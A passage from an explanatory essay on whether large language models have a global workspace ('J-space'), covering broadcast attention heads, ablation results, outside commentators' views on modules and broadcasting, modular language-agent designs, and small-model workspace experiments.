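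| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-space words that stay in the top 25, in the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Reports of a concept that researchers had inserted (54% with all heads) | 9% | No decrease |

This is good evidence that the heads make a causal contribution. They also perform a recognizable operation, copying J-space contents from one position to another. But they shouldn't be counted as specialist modules, because under the theory they belong, like the brain's long-distance connections, to the broadcasting system that serves the specialists. A count of all heads would include both broadcasting heads and specialists.

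The feed-forward networks seem more like receivers of the broadcast. In the workspace layers, they amplified J-space vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but there was no such difference for the directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write. Experts are also feed-forward networks, so they may well respond the same way, but a whole layer's average response doesn't show which experts use the information. Nanda also computed the J-space for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model, and found it worked reasonably well, though he didn't check this thoroughly, so measuring each expert's response to the J-space seems feasible.

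### A set, a stream or a workspace

The outside researchers Anthropic invited to comment on the paper disagree about how much it establishes. Dehaene and Naccache, the most enthusiastic, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it gives their theory a testable, mechanistic version. They note that the architecture starts with no separation between encapsulated modules and a workspace, and conclude that "such a distinction appears with training".

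The second half of this goes further than the evidence. The experiments separate the J-space from the rest of the model, but they don't show that the rest is divided into modules. The differences from the brain that Dehaene and Naccache discuss at length mostly concern the workspace itself. For example, the J-space has no neurons of its own, its activity doesn't sustain itself through loops, and its apparent capacity of 25 items is well above the three or four usually estimated for human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache add that those 25 vectors may represent only a few coherent ideas.

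Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are more cautious, and they separate three claims:

| Claim | What it requires | Their view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible use | Strong |
| Privileged stream | These representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms for entry and effect | Suggestive, not yet convincing |
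| Workspace in the theory's sense | The stream also integrates modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them | Modules not shown; broad influence shown, but not broadcast in the traditional sense |

A model could have a privileged set of representations without a stream. For example, some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, while the two groups hardly affect each other. All of them might show up in the J-space, since the method picks out whatever tends to influence future words, but they would have little else in common.

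The broadcast heads are evidence against this possibility because they suggest a shared mechanism, but the commentators consider the result inconclusive. The heads' scores are averages over many vectors, so the heads might carry only fragments of the J-space, or carry it imperfectly. The commentators would find the result more convincing if some heads carried nearly all of the J-space accurately.

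The missing specialists also matter for broadcasting. In the traditional theory, as Butlin and colleagues describe it, the broadcast is global because every computation takes place inside a module that receives the workspace's contents, even though some computations never receive them directly. They suspect that a language model consists of many circuits of widely varying sophistication. A circuit might then neither receive the workspace's contents nor belong to a module that does, in which case it isn't clear what "global" would mean.

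An experiment with a Spanish passage shows why counting specialists is difficult. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model answered questions about the passage as if it were French but continued the text in Spanish. The mechanism that keeps the text in Spanish evidently doesn't depend on that part of the J-space. The broadcast may still be global if this mechanism belongs to a language module that also receives the J-space's contents, but if it is a separate circuit, the broadcast hasn't reached it.

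Butlin and colleagues don't object to Anthropic's use of the term "global workspace". They suspect that many of the architectural requirements of global workspace theory may be specific to humans, and they want to be clear about what Anthropic's paper found. Nanda takes no position on the comparison with the theory and considers it the least interesting of the paper's claims. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory, but his team reproduced only some of the results in a smaller model. Its attempts to replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the model was less capable or the team made mistakes.

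### Modules outside the network

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for modules at a higher level, in language agents. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores the results as text, such as records of what the agent has observed, believes and plans to do. Their argument starts from four conditions for consciousness, which they derive from global workspace theory:

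1. The system contains modules that process information in parallel.
2. Representations from these modules compete to enter a workspace, and both the modules and the workspace influence which ones succeed.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates the representations, partly to make them more coherent.
4. It broadcasts the results back to sufficiently many modules.

They arrived at these conditions by asking what a workspace is useful for and by imagining changes to a conscious system. For example, if someone's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, the person would presumably be conscious of more rather than become unconscious, so they drop the requirement of a small capacity. They keep the requirement of modules because, when they imagine taking the modules away from a conscious system, they no longer have a strong intuition that what remains is conscious.

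Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a group of 2023 agents that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps its observations, beliefs, desires and plans in a single list. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents don't clearly have modules, and that nothing competes to enter the list, because everything goes into it. They propose a new design with separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. At regular intervals, items compete to enter the workspace, which admits the 10 most noticeable observations and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency. They argue that this agent would be easy to build and would be conscious if global workspace theory is true.

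Each module in this design can use an entire language model, so it can clearly do very sophisticated work, which is the requirement that gives experts the most trouble. But all three modules may use the same language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that this makes no difference, but it might by Carruthers's standard, because damaging the language model would impair all three modules, whereas deleting the stored beliefs would impair only one. Each expert, by contrast, has its own parameters but does only a little work.

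If the argument succeeds, the modules belong to the agent, not to the language model. The same model could be part of a system with three modules in one program and a system with none in another, so counting its experts would be irrelevant to the question.

### Does a workspace need modules?

A claim about a privileged set of representations doesn't depend on the model having modules, because researchers can test it by changing representations and observing the model's output. Nanda's explanation of why such a set should exist doesn't depend on modules either. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before it is clear which will be useful. If many circuits write and read the same concept, it is efficient for them all to represent it in the same way, regardless of their size or how isolated they are.

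But a workspace also has to be used, which makes modules more important. He and Wu (2026) trained a small language model with four modules that could communicate only through a workspace (*Does the Workspace Do the Work?*). One module could read who held each object, and another could read where each person was. To output the football's location, the model had to combine both pieces of information.

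The researchers tested whether the answering module combined a message with its own knowledge or merely repeated an answer computed elsewhere. In one example text, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In a second text, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers took the message the first module sent while reading the second text and inserted it while the model was answering the question about the first text.

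| What the answering module does with the message | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Repeats the answer it contains | Kitchen |
| Combines "Bill" with its own knowledge of where Bill is | Hospital |

In 97% of cases, the model gave the answer that only combining information could produce, compared with 0.4% when the message was not replaced. Two other models that He and Wu trained differed only in their training data, but one repeated the answer it received while the other combined information. Accuracy and ablation results were the same for both. When a single module could read all the records, it barely used the broadcast.

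These models are tiny, and He and Wu divided the knowledge between modules themselves, so their results don't show that training will produce specialists. They do suggest why a workspace would need specialists, since a part that already has all the information it needs would gain little from another part's message. But the parts only need to have different knowledge, which is a much weaker condition than encapsulation. Experts could meet it even if each served several unrelated topics.

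There is evidence that parts of large models combine J-space contents with knowledge stored in those parts. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "ant" with "spider" while the model was working out how many legs an animal has, its answer changed from 6 to 8. The inserted vector stood for the animal, not the number, so something in the later layers probably supplied the number. The experiment doesn't identify what supplied it, which could have been one expert, a dozen neurons in different experts, or several layers working together.

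He and Wu's method could help to find out. Suppose researchers suspect that certain experts identify a country and others supply facts about it. They could give the model "The capital of the country that makes champagne is" and insert the first group's outputs from "The currency of the country where sushi comes from is". If the model still produced "Paris", the inserted outputs would not have changed its answer. "Yen" would mean they already contained the answer to the other question. "Tokyo" would mean a later part of the model had combined Japan with stored information about capitals. The researchers could then remove experts from the second group to see which of them the answer depends on.
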